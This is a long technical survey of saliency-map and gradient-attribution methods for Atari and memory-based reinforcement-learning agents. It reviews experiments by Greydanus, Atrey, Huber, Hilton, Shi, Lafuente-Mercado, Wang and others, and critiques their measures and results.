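The game may also have been less predictable than the first explanation requires. The Breakout notebook uses version v0 of its game. If the Pong agent also played v0, the software had a 25 percent chance of repeating the agent's previous action, according to Farama's documentation page *Pong*. The software also applied each choice for two, three or four frames, picked at random, according to the documentation of Gym, the library used to train the agents. A fixed series of actions would then soon leave the paddle in the wrong place.

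The same randomness could explain why the map marks the paddle. The hidden state may contain the ball's path, but the agent cannot tell from it whether its last move took effect, so it would need the current frame to find its own paddle. This explanation is also an inference, and it depends on which version of Pong the agent played.

An agent's performance can help to interpret a saliency map that leaves an object unmarked. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps of several partly trained agents marked the maze's corridors but not the ghosts, and those agents failed to avoid the ghosts. Both the maps and the poor play suggested that the agents were not responding to the ghosts. The maps led Greydanus and colleagues to check the rewards, and they found that being caught by a ghost brought a reward of zero, so the game gave no direct penalty. The Pong agent, by contrast, almost always won, so it probably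 had some usable information about the ball.

To distinguish between the two explanations of the Pong map, researchers could save the game while the ball is crossing the middle of the screen and continue it twice, once unchanged and once with the ball travelling at a different angle. An agent executing a fixed series of actions would send its paddle to the same place both times, apart from any randomness in the game, while an agent that follows the ball would adjust. If the agent adjusted, the researchers could copy the hidden state from the altered rally into the original one shortly before the ball arrived, leaving the current frame unchanged. If the paddle then headed for the altered ball's destination, the hidden state must carry information about the ball's path.

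A simpler test would apply the same blur to the ball in each of the last $k$ frames and recompute the hidden state for each $k$. If the agent's memory stores the ball's path, the saliency score should rise as $k$ grows. If the agent is partway through a fixed series of actions, blurring the ball in any number of the frames since the series began should have little effect.

### Shrinking the memory by one percent

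In a blog post about the project, Greydanus (2017) called the omission of memory "one major limitation" of the technique and wrote that memory plays a key role in the agents' policies. In their preliminary memory test, Greydanus and colleagues shrank the LSTM's cell state by 1 percent at each time step and measured how much the policy changed. They did not blur the cell state, because its neighbouring numbers are not spatially related.

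In Pong and Breakout, the change had its largest effect just before the ball reached the paddle. The pattern in Space Invaders was less clear. The Pong result is consistent with the agent using memory to meet the ball, but Greydanus and colleagues cautioned that the policy might be most sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. A small error in the paddle's position matters more just before contact than when the ball is far away. If every disturbance had three times its usual effect on the logits just before contact, a memory score that squares the change in logits would be nine times higher, even if the agent relied on memory no more than usual.

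Researchers could control for this by also reducing each of the 800 numbers that describe the current frame by 1 percent at the same moments and comparing the two effects. If both rose by the same factor before contact, the peak would reflect general sensitivity. If the effect of the memory change rose more, that would be evidence that memory matters more at that point.

The test also gives one score for the entire memory at each step, so it cannot show whether the important information is the ball's path, the last action or something else, or which frame it came from. The size of the score is hard to interpret too. Shrinking the recall agent's stored cue from 1 to 0.99 gives a squared score of 0.00005, although the cue completely determines the turn.

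### Hint pixels and the student survey

The strongest evidence for the maps comes from agents that Greydanus and colleagues trained to use a shortcut. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame that encoded the action an expert agent ranked highest, and trained new agents to predict the expert's policy from these frames. These agents could copy the hints and ignore the rest of the game, so Greydanus and colleagues called them overfit. Control agents were trained the same way, but their hint pixels were random, so they had to rely on the game itself.

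Training stopped after three million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human level. Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the overfit agents from the others by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly differed in Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout, and the overfit agents' maps marked the hint pixels. This is a better test than the strategy videos because the researchers knew from the training what the maps should show. Scrambling the hints during play would confirm that the overfit agents depended on them.

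To find out whether the maps could help non-experts, Greydanus and colleagues surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University. The students watched videos of an overfit agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. Without maps, 11 students (35.5 percent) correctly chose the control agent as having the more robust strategy, and 15 (48.4 percent) chose the overfit agent. With maps, 18 (58.1 percent) chose the control agent and 8 (25.8 percent) chose the overfit agent. The number who could not tell stayed at 5 (16.1 percent).

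The sample was small, and every student saw the maps second, so a second viewing could account for part of the change. But the students' written comments suggest that the maps were the main reason. They generally said they had changed their answer after seeing that the overfit agent depended on "the green dots". Before seeing the maps, 67.7 percent said that agent mainly used information from the ball, and afterwards the same percentage named the hint pixels.

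Single-frame attribution works well here because each hint contains the answer for the current move. Although the agents had an LSTM, they could choose the matching action without remembering earlier hints, since each frame brought a new one. In the chain-rule sum from the previous section, only the current frame's term matters for such an agent. Blurring the hint removes the reason for the action, and the method misses nothing important by leaving the hidden state intact.

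The experiment could be changed slightly so that each hint appeared ten frames before the move it described, which is possible when the agents learn from recorded games. An overfit agent would then have to keep the hints in its hidden state until it needed them. Blurring the hint in the current frame would not affect the current move, so the map would leave the hint pixels unmarked. Students watching the video would lose the clue that had helped them identify the overfit agent.

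## Experiments that test saliency maps by changing the game

With most trained agents, unlike those given hint pixels, nobody knows in advance what a saliency map should show, so a wrong map can look convincing. Atrey and colleagues surveyed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. They collected 46 claims from these 11 papers. In all 46, researchers treated bright regions as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also offered an explanation of the behaviour. Only 3 of the 46 claims had support from any further experiment.

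Annasamy and Sycara ran two of those experiments because they suspected their agents had memorised their games. They put an extra pellet beside a route that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had followed in training, and the agent went past and did not collect it. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. Rupprecht and colleagues ran the third experiment on an agent that steers a submarine in Seaquest. They suspected it had not learned to surface for oxygen, and in further games it mostly died of suffocation.

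Some of the other claims were unfalsifiable. For instance, Zahavy and colleagues wrote that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver who was "misunderstood as an enemy". Atrey and colleagues objected that it is unclear what observation could show this to be false.

### Changing the pixels or changing the game

Atrey and colleagues call a blur a distortion because it changes the picture but not the game's state. They instead changed the state and had the game draw the new screen, using Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object.

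Changing the game's state is a useful test if the change preserves the concept being tested. For example, moving the wall in Breakout sideways preserves a tunnel through it. But in a game with enemies, moving the player also changes its distance from each of them, so a change in behaviour afterwards could have several causes.

Atrey and colleagues also proposed a standard form for claims based on saliency maps:

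$$X \text{ is salient} \implies \text{the agent has learned } R, \text{ resulting in } B$$

Here $X$ is a set of objects, $R$ is something the network represents and $B$ is behaviour over many frames. For the Breakout tunnel, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, and it therefore moves the paddle to send the ball towards it. If the agent has learned $R$, the map should show a similar pattern after a change to the game that leaves the tunnel intact.

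### The tunnel, the score and the enemies

They tested three such claims on agents trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C. For each test they drew gradient maps, blur maps and object maps. To make an object map, they covered one whole object with the background colour and measured how the network's output changed.

One experiment in Breakout moved the wall sideways. The saliency marks on the tunnel faded when the wall moved left and grew stronger when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, a further test also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern still did not reappear around the tunnel. The strength of the marks therefore depended heavily on where the tunnel was.

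This counts against the claim that the agent responds to tunnels in general. It is weaker evidence about the tunnels the agent digs itself, because the agent may have learned to recognise them only where they usually appear in its games. The test also compared saliency maps rather than paddle movements. A direct test of aiming would move the wall, let the game continue, and record where the agent sent the ball.

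The second claim concerned Amidar, a game in which the player covers a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the maps as the player. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent that repeats its moves sees the same scores at the same places, and it could use the score to keep its place in a memorised route. To test this, Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways:

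- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one number between 0 and 200 for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and lowered it by 1 to 20 at every step.

They averaged 50 runs of each over 1,000 steps. All four changes affected the agent's reward, typically because it died early, but the brightness of the score followed almost the same course as in an ordinary game. On the object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. Atrey and colleagues describe all but one of these correlations as insignificant, although their appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The relationship in those three cases is real but weak, since even a correlation of 0.274 accounts for only about 7.5 percent of the variation.

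The maps correctly marked the score as important, since changing it changed how the agent played. But the score's brightness on a map measures how strongly the action scores respond when the display disappears, not whether that response is good. Suppose the agent has learned to turn left at a junction when the score is 120 and right when it is 130. If the display wrongly shows 130, the map can look the same because the agent still depends on the display as much as before. The agent turns the wrong way, every later frame is different, and an enemy may catch it fifty steps later. The reward includes these consequences, which no single frame's map can show.

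The third claim came from the impression that enemies in Amidar look brighter on saliency maps when they are close to the player, which suggests that the agent watches nearby enemies to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the object maps showed no consistent relationship between brightness and distance. The correlations for the five enemies ranged from −0.298 to 0.119. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer or further away, all five correlations were within 0.07 of zero.

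The blur maps show more clearly why the intervention was necessary. In ordinary play, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when they were closer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation was statistically significant for only one of them, and it was weak, at −0.126. The pattern in ordinary play may have come from something that usually accompanies closeness, such as being in a particular part of the board.

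These results do not show that the agent ignored its enemies. In a narrow passage, a player can avoid an enemy only by turning at a junction, so the enemy may matter most while it is still some distance away. The agent might also stay safe by following a memorised route that happens to avoid enemies. To find out whether the agent responds to them, an experimenter would have to move an enemy onto its route and let the game run until the agent changed course or died.

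Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which other experiments must then test. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2022) raised a difficulty with such tests: a hypothesis may fail because the map misrepresented the network, or because the person looking at it drew the wrong conclusion from an accurate map. A wrong conclusion from an accurate map seems to have happened with the Amidar score.

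### Whether a map depends on what the network learned

Huber and colleagues therefore tested the maps without relying on human interpretation. They trained DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and compared five perturbation methods:

| Method | What it changes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | One square patch at a time, filled with a plain colour | The Q-value of the chosen action |
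| Noise Sensitivity | One circle at a time, blurred (the method of Greydanus and colleagues) | The Q-values of all actions together |
| RISE | Many random parts of the screen at once | The chosen action's average Q-value when a pixel is visible |
| LIME | Combinations of regions with similar colours | The weights of a simple model fitted to the agent's responses |
| SARFA | One circle at a time, blurred or blacked out | Changes specific to the chosen action |

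One of their checks replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working backwards. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change a great deal, so one that stays the same must reflect something else, such as the outlines of objects on the screen. They ran this check on 1,000 states from each game.

Most of the methods passed, but the blur method's maps changed little when the output layer was randomized. That layer turns the network's internal activations into values for the actions, so a map that barely depends on it cannot faithfully explain why the agent preferred one action to another.

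The blur itself was not responsible, since black circles produced much the same result. The problem was the formula for the score, which adds up changes across all the actions. If the output layer is linear, with weights $W$, and blurring a region changes the layer before it by $\Delta h$, the score is $\tfrac12\lVert W\Delta h\rVert^2$. For independent random weights with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, its expected value is

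$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\lVert W\Delta h\rVert^2\right] = \tfrac12\, n\sigma^2 \lVert \Delta h\rVert^2$$

where $n$ is the number of actions. On average, then, a random output layer still gives high scores to the regions that most disturb the layer before it. Unless the trained weights strongly favour some kinds of disturbance over others, the original map will show a similar pattern. Huber and colleagues repaired the method by measuring only the chosen action. The score then depends on that action's own weights, and the maps changed far more when those weights became random.

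This finding concerns DQN agents, but Greydanus and colleagues used the same formula to draw their Pong maps. Their policy maps may therefore be better at showing what disturbed the network in general than what made it choose "up" over "down".

### Different maps for actions and values

The other check tests whether the pixels with the highest scores drive the output. Huber and colleagues covered the whole screen, then uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 percent of the total, beginning with the highest-scoring ones. If the map is good, the output should rise quickly.

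They had to decide which output to measure, because a Q-value combines how good the situation is with how good the action is. For the situation, they used the chosen action's Q-value. For the choice of action, they subtracted the average over all the actions:

$$A(I,a) = q(I,a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a'} q(I,a')$$

Suppose an agent assigns its two actions Q-values of 50 and 51. If covering the displayed score lowers these to 40 and 41, the chosen action's Q-value falls by 10, but its advantage stays at 0.5. The score therefore has a large effect on the reward the agent predicts but no effect on which action it chooses.

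Occlusion Sensitivity was best at finding pixels that affected the value, and SARFA was best at finding pixels that affected the choice of action. In Ms. Pac-Man, the other methods frequently highlighted the displayed score, but none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues examined highlighted it. A map of one Q-value can therefore mark objects that indicate how well the agent is doing but don't affect what it does next.

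The results also depended on how the researchers covered the screen. Maps made with black patches did well when the test covered pixels in black and poorly when it covered them in random colours. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps beat all five methods in one version of the test, until the researchers changed the colours or blurring used to make the maps. In Breakout, LIME did best on most measures. No method did well throughout, so Huber and colleagues advise researchers to decide what they want to know before choosing a method.

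These agents received four stacked frames, but each map had one score per screen position, and covering a position hid it in all four frames. A high score for the ball could therefore come from its current position, its earlier positions or the difference between them. A map can pass both checks without showing which of these produced the score.

### Hiding frames from agents with memory

Atrey and colleagues tested only feed-forward agents, which have no hidden state. They expect parts of their approach to work for recurrent agents, but not repeated interventions, because these agents can remember earlier ones. In the Amidar test, a recurrent agent's response to the latest false score could also depend on the false scores before it. If the researchers moved an enemy for one frame, the hidden state could still contain the enemy's old position, and the map would partly measure the agent's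 response to the mismatch between the old and new positions. If they changed the game once and let the agent play on, its hidden state would have time to update, but its whole recent history would also differ, so they could no longer attribute a change in the map to the current frame alone.

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, consider this a reason to doubt the general verdict on saliency maps. They also object that attribution should find what the model relies on, whether or not it matches human concepts. That is a fair criticism of the Breakout test, which assumes that the agent should treat a tunnel the same way wherever the tunnel is. But most of the claims in the survey were about human concepts such as aiming, so testing them in those terms was reasonable.

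To make maps that span several frames, Shi and colleagues trained a second network to hide as much of a four-frame stack as possible while keeping the agent's actions and value estimates close to the originals over whole episodes. In a driving game, the maps marked cars in both the current frame and earlier ones, more faintly in older frames.

They then hid parts of different frames while the agent played. Hiding parts of any one of the three older frames made little difference. Hiding parts of the newest frame lowered performance more, hiding parts of the newest two lowered it further, and performance nearly collapsed when they hid parts of the newest three. Testing the older frames only one at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered much. The frames overlap in content, so the agent can get some of the same information about movement from those that remain, as in the earlier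 example of $\max(x_1,x_2)$.

In a separate experiment, Shi and colleagues trained recurrent agents with different numbers of input frames. The agent that received one frame at a time performed badly, and performance improved as they added frames. The one-frame agent's maps gave almost no weight to earlier frames. Shi and colleagues concluded that recurrence alone is generally not enough for agents that play from images, perhaps because sparse rewards give too little guidance about what to store.

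Other recurrent agents have played well with single frames, including Hausknecht and Stone's Flickering Pong agent and the Pong agent of Greydanus and colleagues. The result is therefore better evidence about the agents tested than about recurrence in general. It does show that a map concentrated on the current frame can mean either that the agent has stored what it needs from earlier frames or that it has failed to learn to use them. Poor play with single frames suggests that it has failed to learn.

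Shi and colleagues also tested whether the marked pixels were enough to play a game. They trained new agents that each saw only the pixels chosen by one method. In Enduro, agents scored 2,903 with the pixels from Shi and colleagues' method, 2,369 with SARFA's, 1,741 with the blur method's and 819 with a gradient method's. The test measures performance over whole games, and a high score shows that the pixels contain useful information. It doesn't show that the original agent relied on that information, because the new agents could learn to use the pixels differently.

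### An agent with its velocity painted on the screen

The best case for attribution comes from a game in which researchers had already removed much of the problem of memory. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied an agent that plays CoinRun, where the player runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and chasms to reach a coin. The game generates new levels at random, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them.

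The agent had no memory and received one 64 by 64 pixel image at a time. Two small squares in the top left corner of each image showed its horizontal and vertical velocity as shades of grey. Hilton and colleagues state that the squares let the network infer the agent's motion from a single frame, and that they chose a network without recurrence to avoid having to visualise several frames at once. Enemies also had white trails, which could help the network infer which way they were moving.

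A single-frame map can therefore cover everything this agent uses, including its velocity. Attribution succeeded in CoinRun, where the frame contains the agent's whole input, but this does not show how well the method would work on an agent that had to remember its motion.

Hilton and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a hidden layer instead of the pixels. They grouped that layer's activations into a few features and found that some responded to recognisable objects, such as buzzsaws or enemies moving left. To check this, they edited the network's weights to remove one feature at a time. If $v$ is the direction in activation space that corresponds to buzzsaws, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

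$$P = I - \frac{vv^{\top}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

which deletes the part of the activations that lies along $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged. If they had identified the feature correctly, the edited agent should run into buzzsaws but still avoid other dangers.

They tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels:

| Agent | Failures from buzzsaws | From enemies moving left | From enemies moving right |
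|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

The damage was specific, except that collisions with enemies moving right also rose by a smaller amount, perhaps because enemies can change direction. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible map, because Hilton and colleagues predicted how the agent would fail over whole levels and then observed those failures.

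The explanation was still incomplete. With the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed because of them on 32.20 percent of levels. Removing the feature produced only about 39 percent of the increase in failures that invisibility caused, and repeated edits could not raise that share much above half without harming the agent's other abilities. The network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws that did not appear in the maps.

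The agent's failures show how its lack of memory makes the maps easier to interpret. In one level, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the agent drifted towards the buzzsaw in mid-air because the current frame didn't show it. No map could mark the hidden buzzsaw, and its absence from the frame correctly explained this agent's mistake. If a recurrent agent had made the same mistake, the map would also have left the buzzsaw unmarked, but researchers would have had to find out whether the agent had forgotten the buzzsaw or had remembered it and misjudged the jump.

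Hilton and colleagues also warn that individual scores can be misleading. A coin and a long wall appear together at the end of every level. If the value estimate should rise by 2 percent there, the network could add 1 percent for each, or add 3 percent for the coin and subtract 1 percent for the wall. Both give the same prediction in ordinary levels, but in the second case the map would show the wall lowering the value estimate. For similar reasons, a high score for the coin does not show that the agent is pursuing the coin rather than the end of the level. Moving the coin away from the end would test which one the agent pursues.

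Random levels also seemed to matter. In an agent trained on only 100 levels, the features the researchers found focused on irrelevant background objects, and the agent appeared to have memorised how long each level would take. The Amidar agent's dependence on the score may have a similar cause, since its game also offered little variety.

Saliency maps can also help find mistakes in an agent's code. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a Seaquest agent that scored over 3,000 points, so its score didn't suggest a fault. But the gradients for its value stream were strong and chaotic, which led them to find two errors in how they had connected the network. They judged the maps by eye and usually looked only at the last frame of the input. These limitations matter less for debugging, because a programmer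 can confirm a suspected error by checking the code.

### Tests that compare many agents

Most experiments on saliency maps for agents still use Atari games, according to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Beylier, Selder and colleagues used these games to test whether the maps could predict which agents would cope with a change. They trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms and added up the saliency of each object over a fixed set of frames. The bricks accounted for about 60 percent of the total in agents trained with DQN and its variant QR-DQN, but only about 20 percent in agents trained with A2C and PPO.

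Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost most of their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of them. The differences in saliency also appeared with three other attribution methods. The test covered only four algorithms, so something else about DQN and QR-DQN could have caused both the bright bricks in their saliency maps and the drop in reward. But the test did connect the maps to results over whole games.

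There was a similar connection in a version of Pong with two balls. When agents could reach only one ball, they usually went for the one with the higher saliency, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this. These results are compatible with those from Amidar. Saliency averaged over many frames can indicate which objects an agent depends on, even if changes in brightness predict little about how well it will play.

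In another test, they trained a simulated arm to press one of four buttons, using both vision and the positions of its joints. The agents gave the buttons little attention if the buttons stayed in the same places during training, and significantly more if the buttons moved. An agent can evidently learn to act on an object without giving it much attention when its position is predictable. That makes both explanations for the ball missing from the Pong map, a fixed series of actions and a remembered path, more plausible.

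All these studies have to infer what a correct map would look like. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, built a system in which researchers can check this directly. They rewrote the Atari 2600 console as a program that gradients can pass through and that exactly reproduces the memory and screen of 64 games. In Space Invaders, the ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick was zero everywhere, even though the joystick moves the cannon. The console stores the cannon's position as a whole number, and a gradient cannot pass through a value that changes only in jumps. When Maier and colleagues replaced that step with a smooth approximation, the entire gradient for "right" fell on the cannon.

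They have not yet applied the system to a trained agent or compared attribution methods on it. It could eventually let researchers estimate an earlier frame's influence through the game, which the chain-rule sum for a recurrent agent leaves out. The estimate would depend on the approximations they used wherever the game changes discontinuously.

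## Tracing a decision back through memory with gradients

A single-frame map leaves out earlier frames because it holds the hidden state fixed. To include them, researchers can let the hidden state vary. They record an episode, run its frames through the recurrent agent again, and differentiate the latest action scores with respect to every frame. This computes all the terms of the chain-rule sum instead of only the first. It takes little compute, since a single backward pass through the recorded steps gives the derivatives of one output with respect to all the earlier frames.

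The repair works for the recall agent because the traced gradient marks only the cue that decided its turn. In trained networks, however, a decision has a nonzero derivative with respect to nearly every past frame, and a hundred heat maps for one decision are hard to interpret. Two recent measures, Temporal Range and recall density, therefore summarise how an agent's derivatives are spread over the past.

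### Temporal Range

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues consider a window of $T$ steps in which the agent produces an output $y_s$ at each step $s$. For each frame $x_t$, they take the size of its effect on every later output and average:

$$w_t = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{s=t+1}^{T}\left\lVert \frac{\partial y_s}{\partial x_t}\right\rVert$$

Temporal Range is the average distance of the frames from the end of the window, weighted by these effects:

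$$\hat\rho_T = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,(T-t)}{\sum_t w_t}$$

If a frame two steps back has weight 3, a frame ten steps back has weight 1, and all others have weight 0, the range is $(3\times 2 + 1\times 10)/4 = 4$ steps.

They justify the weighted average with two requirements for linear functions. A function of one frame $k$ steps back must score $k$, and a combination of functions of different frames must score the average of their scores, weighted by size. Only a weighted average lag satisfies both. Multiplying all the outputs by a constant doesn't change this average, so agents remain comparable even when their action scores have different scales.

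They trained agents with four kinds of memory: an LSTM; a GRU, which is a simpler gated layer; LEM, which is designed for long sequences; and LinOSS, whose memory update is linear. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and the current observation is nearly enough to act well. Two harder versions hide the positions, and one of them also adds noise. In Repeat First, the agent must later recall an early value. In Copy, it must output the observation from exactly $k$ steps ago, so the true lag is known.

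They also ran window ablations to check whether the agents needed the history that the gradients pointed to. At every step, they rebuilt the hidden state from only the last $m$ observations, with $m$ ranging from 1 to 64 in powers of two, and recorded the return. The table gives each agent's Temporal Range, followed in brackets by the window that gave the highest return.

| Task | LEM | GRU | LSTM | LinOSS |
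|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 9.9 (4) | 1.9 (1) | 9.6 (1) | 12.4 (64) |
| CartPole, positions hidden | 12.5 (8) | 4.4 (8) | 13.7 (16) | 12.5 (16) |
| CartPole, hidden and noisy | 12.3 (16) | 9.8 (16) | 15.3 (16) | 14.2 (8) |
| Repeat First | 17.8 (1) | 3.7 (8) | 12.5 (16) | 21.2 (16) |
| Copy, $k=1$ | 10.6 (4) | 8.4 (2) | 12.3 (2) | 11.1 (4) |
| Copy, $k=3$ | 12.1 (16) | 7.9 (8) | 17.3 (4) | 13.3 (4) |
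| Copy, $k=5$ | 15.1 (8) | 10.5 (8) | 17.3 (8) | 14.7 (8) |
| Copy, $k=10$ | 16.6 (16) | 12.2 (16) | 15.9 (16) | 16.7 (16) |

The range rises when a task demands more memory. It rose for all four agents when the cart's position was hidden, though barely for LinOSS. In Copy, it rose by 3.6 to 6.0 steps between $k=1$ and $k=10$, while the true lag rose by 9.

Several statements in the paper don't match its own tables. According to the abstract, the range is small in fully observed control, but three of the four CartPole agents have ranges between 9.6 and 12.4. LEM's range on CartPole is about 3 in one passage and near 10 in another, and the table supports the second figure. According to the text, CartPole agents did worse with only the current observation, but the GRU and the LSTM did best with a window of one. According to a caption, every architecture performed strongly, but half of the 32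 returns it describes are below 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Why a lag of one step measures as eight

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues present the Copy task as a calibration test, but the result for $k=1$ looks like a failure. The measured ranges run from 8.4 to 12.3, while the correct value is 1. Poor learning cannot explain this for the GRU and LEM agents, whose returns on the task were about 0.98.

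Most of the error comes from the formula. Their proof that the range equals $k$ assumes an agent that produces an output only at the last step. The trained agents act at every step, but the formula still measures each frame's distance from the end of the window, however soon after the frame its effect occurred. For a perfect copier, each frame affects one later output, so averaging over the $T-t$ later outputs gives it a weight of $1/(T-t)$. The range is then

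$$\hat\rho_T = \frac{T-k}{\sum_{\ell=k}^{T-1} 1/\ell}$$

With their 32-step window, this equals 7.7 for $k=1$, 11.5 for $k=3$, 13.9 for $k=5$ and 18.4 for $k=10$. The GRU's 8.4 at $k=1$ is close to what a perfect copier would get. Its 12.2 at $k=10$ is well below the perfect copier's 18.4, and that GRU had a return of only 0.465, so it is a coincidence that 12.2 is the measurement closest to the true lag.

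A variant in the appendix supports this diagnosis. When they replaced the average over later outputs with the maximum, most of the ranges came out near 16 whatever the task. If every frame has about the same maximum effect on some later output, all the weights are equal, and the average distance from the end of a 32-step window is exactly 16. The number then describes the window and not the agent. Measuring each effect from the output it reaches would avoid the problem:

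$$\hat\rho' = \frac{\sum_{t<s}\lVert \partial y_s/\partial x_t\rVert\,(s-t)}{\sum_{t<s}\lVert \partial y_s/\partial x_t\rVert}$$

For a perfect copier this gives $k$ at every window length.

Both versions leave out a frame's effect on the output at its own step. An agent whose output is $y_s = x_s + 0.001\,x_{s-1}$ depends almost entirely on the current frame, but it has the same Temporal Range, 7.7, as an agent that copies the previous frame. A range of 10 on CartPole might therefore reflect a long memory that has almost no influence on the agent's actions.

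Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also suggest training a LEM agent on the same task and measuring that instead when researchers cannot compute the original agent's gradients. Their table is a good argument against this, since on CartPole a LEM substitute for the GRU would have given 9.9 steps instead of 1.9.

### What window ablations add

The window ablations recover the true lag better than the gradients do. An agent needs $k+1$ observations to copy the observation from $k$ steps ago, so the four Copy tasks require 2, 4, 6 and 11 observations. The smallest tested windows that hold that many are 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the best window was this size in 12 of the 16 cases.

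An ablation removes frames and measures the effect on reward, so it doesn't depend on how small changes to pixels spread through the network. However, an agent that has always had a long history may respond badly to a hidden state built from only two frames, because that state is unfamiliar. An ablation also gives one number for a whole window, so it cannot show which frame in the window mattered. It is also uninformative for agents that never learned the task. For example, LEM's best window on Repeat First was a single observation, even though the task requires recalling an earlier one, but its ordinary return there was only 0.54.

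In a further test, they used the range to choose a window for larger LEM agents. On Copy with $k=10$, the range of 16.6 led to a recommended window of 18 observations, and the agent scored 0.979. With half that window, it scored 0.052. No agent can copy an observation from ten steps ago with only nine observations, so the low score was certain in advance. The test shows that the recommended window was long enough, but a window of 11 might have done as well.

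Surprisingly, agents in the same test scored higher when they lost their older observations. The agent with the 18-observation window scored 0.979, compared with 0.561 with its ordinary, uninterrupted memory. On noisy CartPole, the score rose from 0.474 to 0.953 when the agent lost everything older than its window. Part of the difference may come from the measurement, because the lower scores were recorded at the end of training, when agents still explore. If the scores are comparable, the older observations were hurting performance.

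### Value smearing

Researchers have to know which frames are irrelevant before they can say that an agent depends on old frames it should ignore. Wang and colleagues built a set of paired games, called POPGym Arcade, that makes this possible. In the fully observed version of each game, the current frame contains everything that bears on future reward, so an ideal value estimate would give earlier frames no weight.

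They trained agents with seven memory models on both versions of the ten games. The models included a GRU, a transformer and the linear recurrent unit (LRU), which updates its hidden state linearly. Every network also had a skip connection that passed the current frame around the memory, so an agent could learn to ignore its memory.

Scores alone were a poor guide to how well the memory worked. In the easy, fully observed version of the game BattleShip, a network without memory scored 0.70 and the transformer scored 0.20. Memory was not needed there, so the transformer's lower score must come from something else, such as harder training. Wang and colleagues call this difference in scores memory bias, and they separately measure how much an agent loses when part of the state is hidden. Two models with nearly equal average scores on the partially observed games, 0.469 and 0.471, differed by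 about 0.09 on each measure, with one coping better with hidden information and the other losing less from having a memory.

They then differentiated the Q-values at the end of an episode with respect to every frame. If $g_t$ is the total size of the derivatives for frame $o_t$, its recall density is its share of the total:

$$\delta_Q(t) = \frac{g_t}{\sum_{i=0}^{n} g_i}, \qquad g_t = \sum_{a}\left\lVert \frac{\partial Q(\hat s_n, a)}{\partial o_t}\right\rVert_1$$

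Here $\hat s_n$ is what the memory passes to the rest of the network at the last step $n$. They averaged the shares over many episodes, rescaling time to run from 0 to 1 because episodes differ in length. Unlike Temporal Range, recall density includes the current frame.

In the fully observed games, all of the density should fall on the last frame, but frames from the first two-thirds of an episode had a substantial share in every game and with every memory model. The gradient maps marked even early frames that showed an empty board. Wang and colleagues call this value smearing. It also appeared with a second value-based training method, and it affected the action probabilities with a policy-gradient method.

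The smearing could be legitimate even in a fully observed game. If an agent's later actions depend on its memory, so does the reward that its Q-values predict, and the history could then help it predict accurately. But this doesn't explain the smearing in CartPole. It remained when the researchers set the discount factor to 0, so that the network had to predict only the immediate reward, which no later action can affect.

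### A fault of the gradient or a fact about the agent

Recall density is a share, so it can make a weak influence look strong. Suppose an episode has 100 frames, and each of the 99 old ones has a derivative 2 percent the size of the current frame's. Their sum is 1.98 times the current frame's derivative, or 66 percent of the density. Yet no single old frame would matter much, and in ordinary play their small effects might largely cancel.

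A derivative can also measure the response to a change that never happens in the game. For example, a value estimate might equal $x_t + 0.5\,c_{t-20}$, where $x_t$ comes from the current frame and $c_{t-20}$ is the brightness, 20 steps ago, of a corner pixel that is always black. The old frame then gets a third of the recall density. The gradient is correct, since the network would respond if the pixel lit up, but in normal play the old frame never affects the estimate.

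A method that only observes behaviour would not detect this kind of dependence. *Memory Lens* (Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin, 2016) estimates how much memory an agent uses from the statistical relation between its history and its current action, without intervening. The estimate is a lower bound on the memory that any agent would need to behave in that way. An agent can behave as if it had no memory even though its network is sensitive to old frames, and that sensitivity shows in its behaviour only when something unusual happens.

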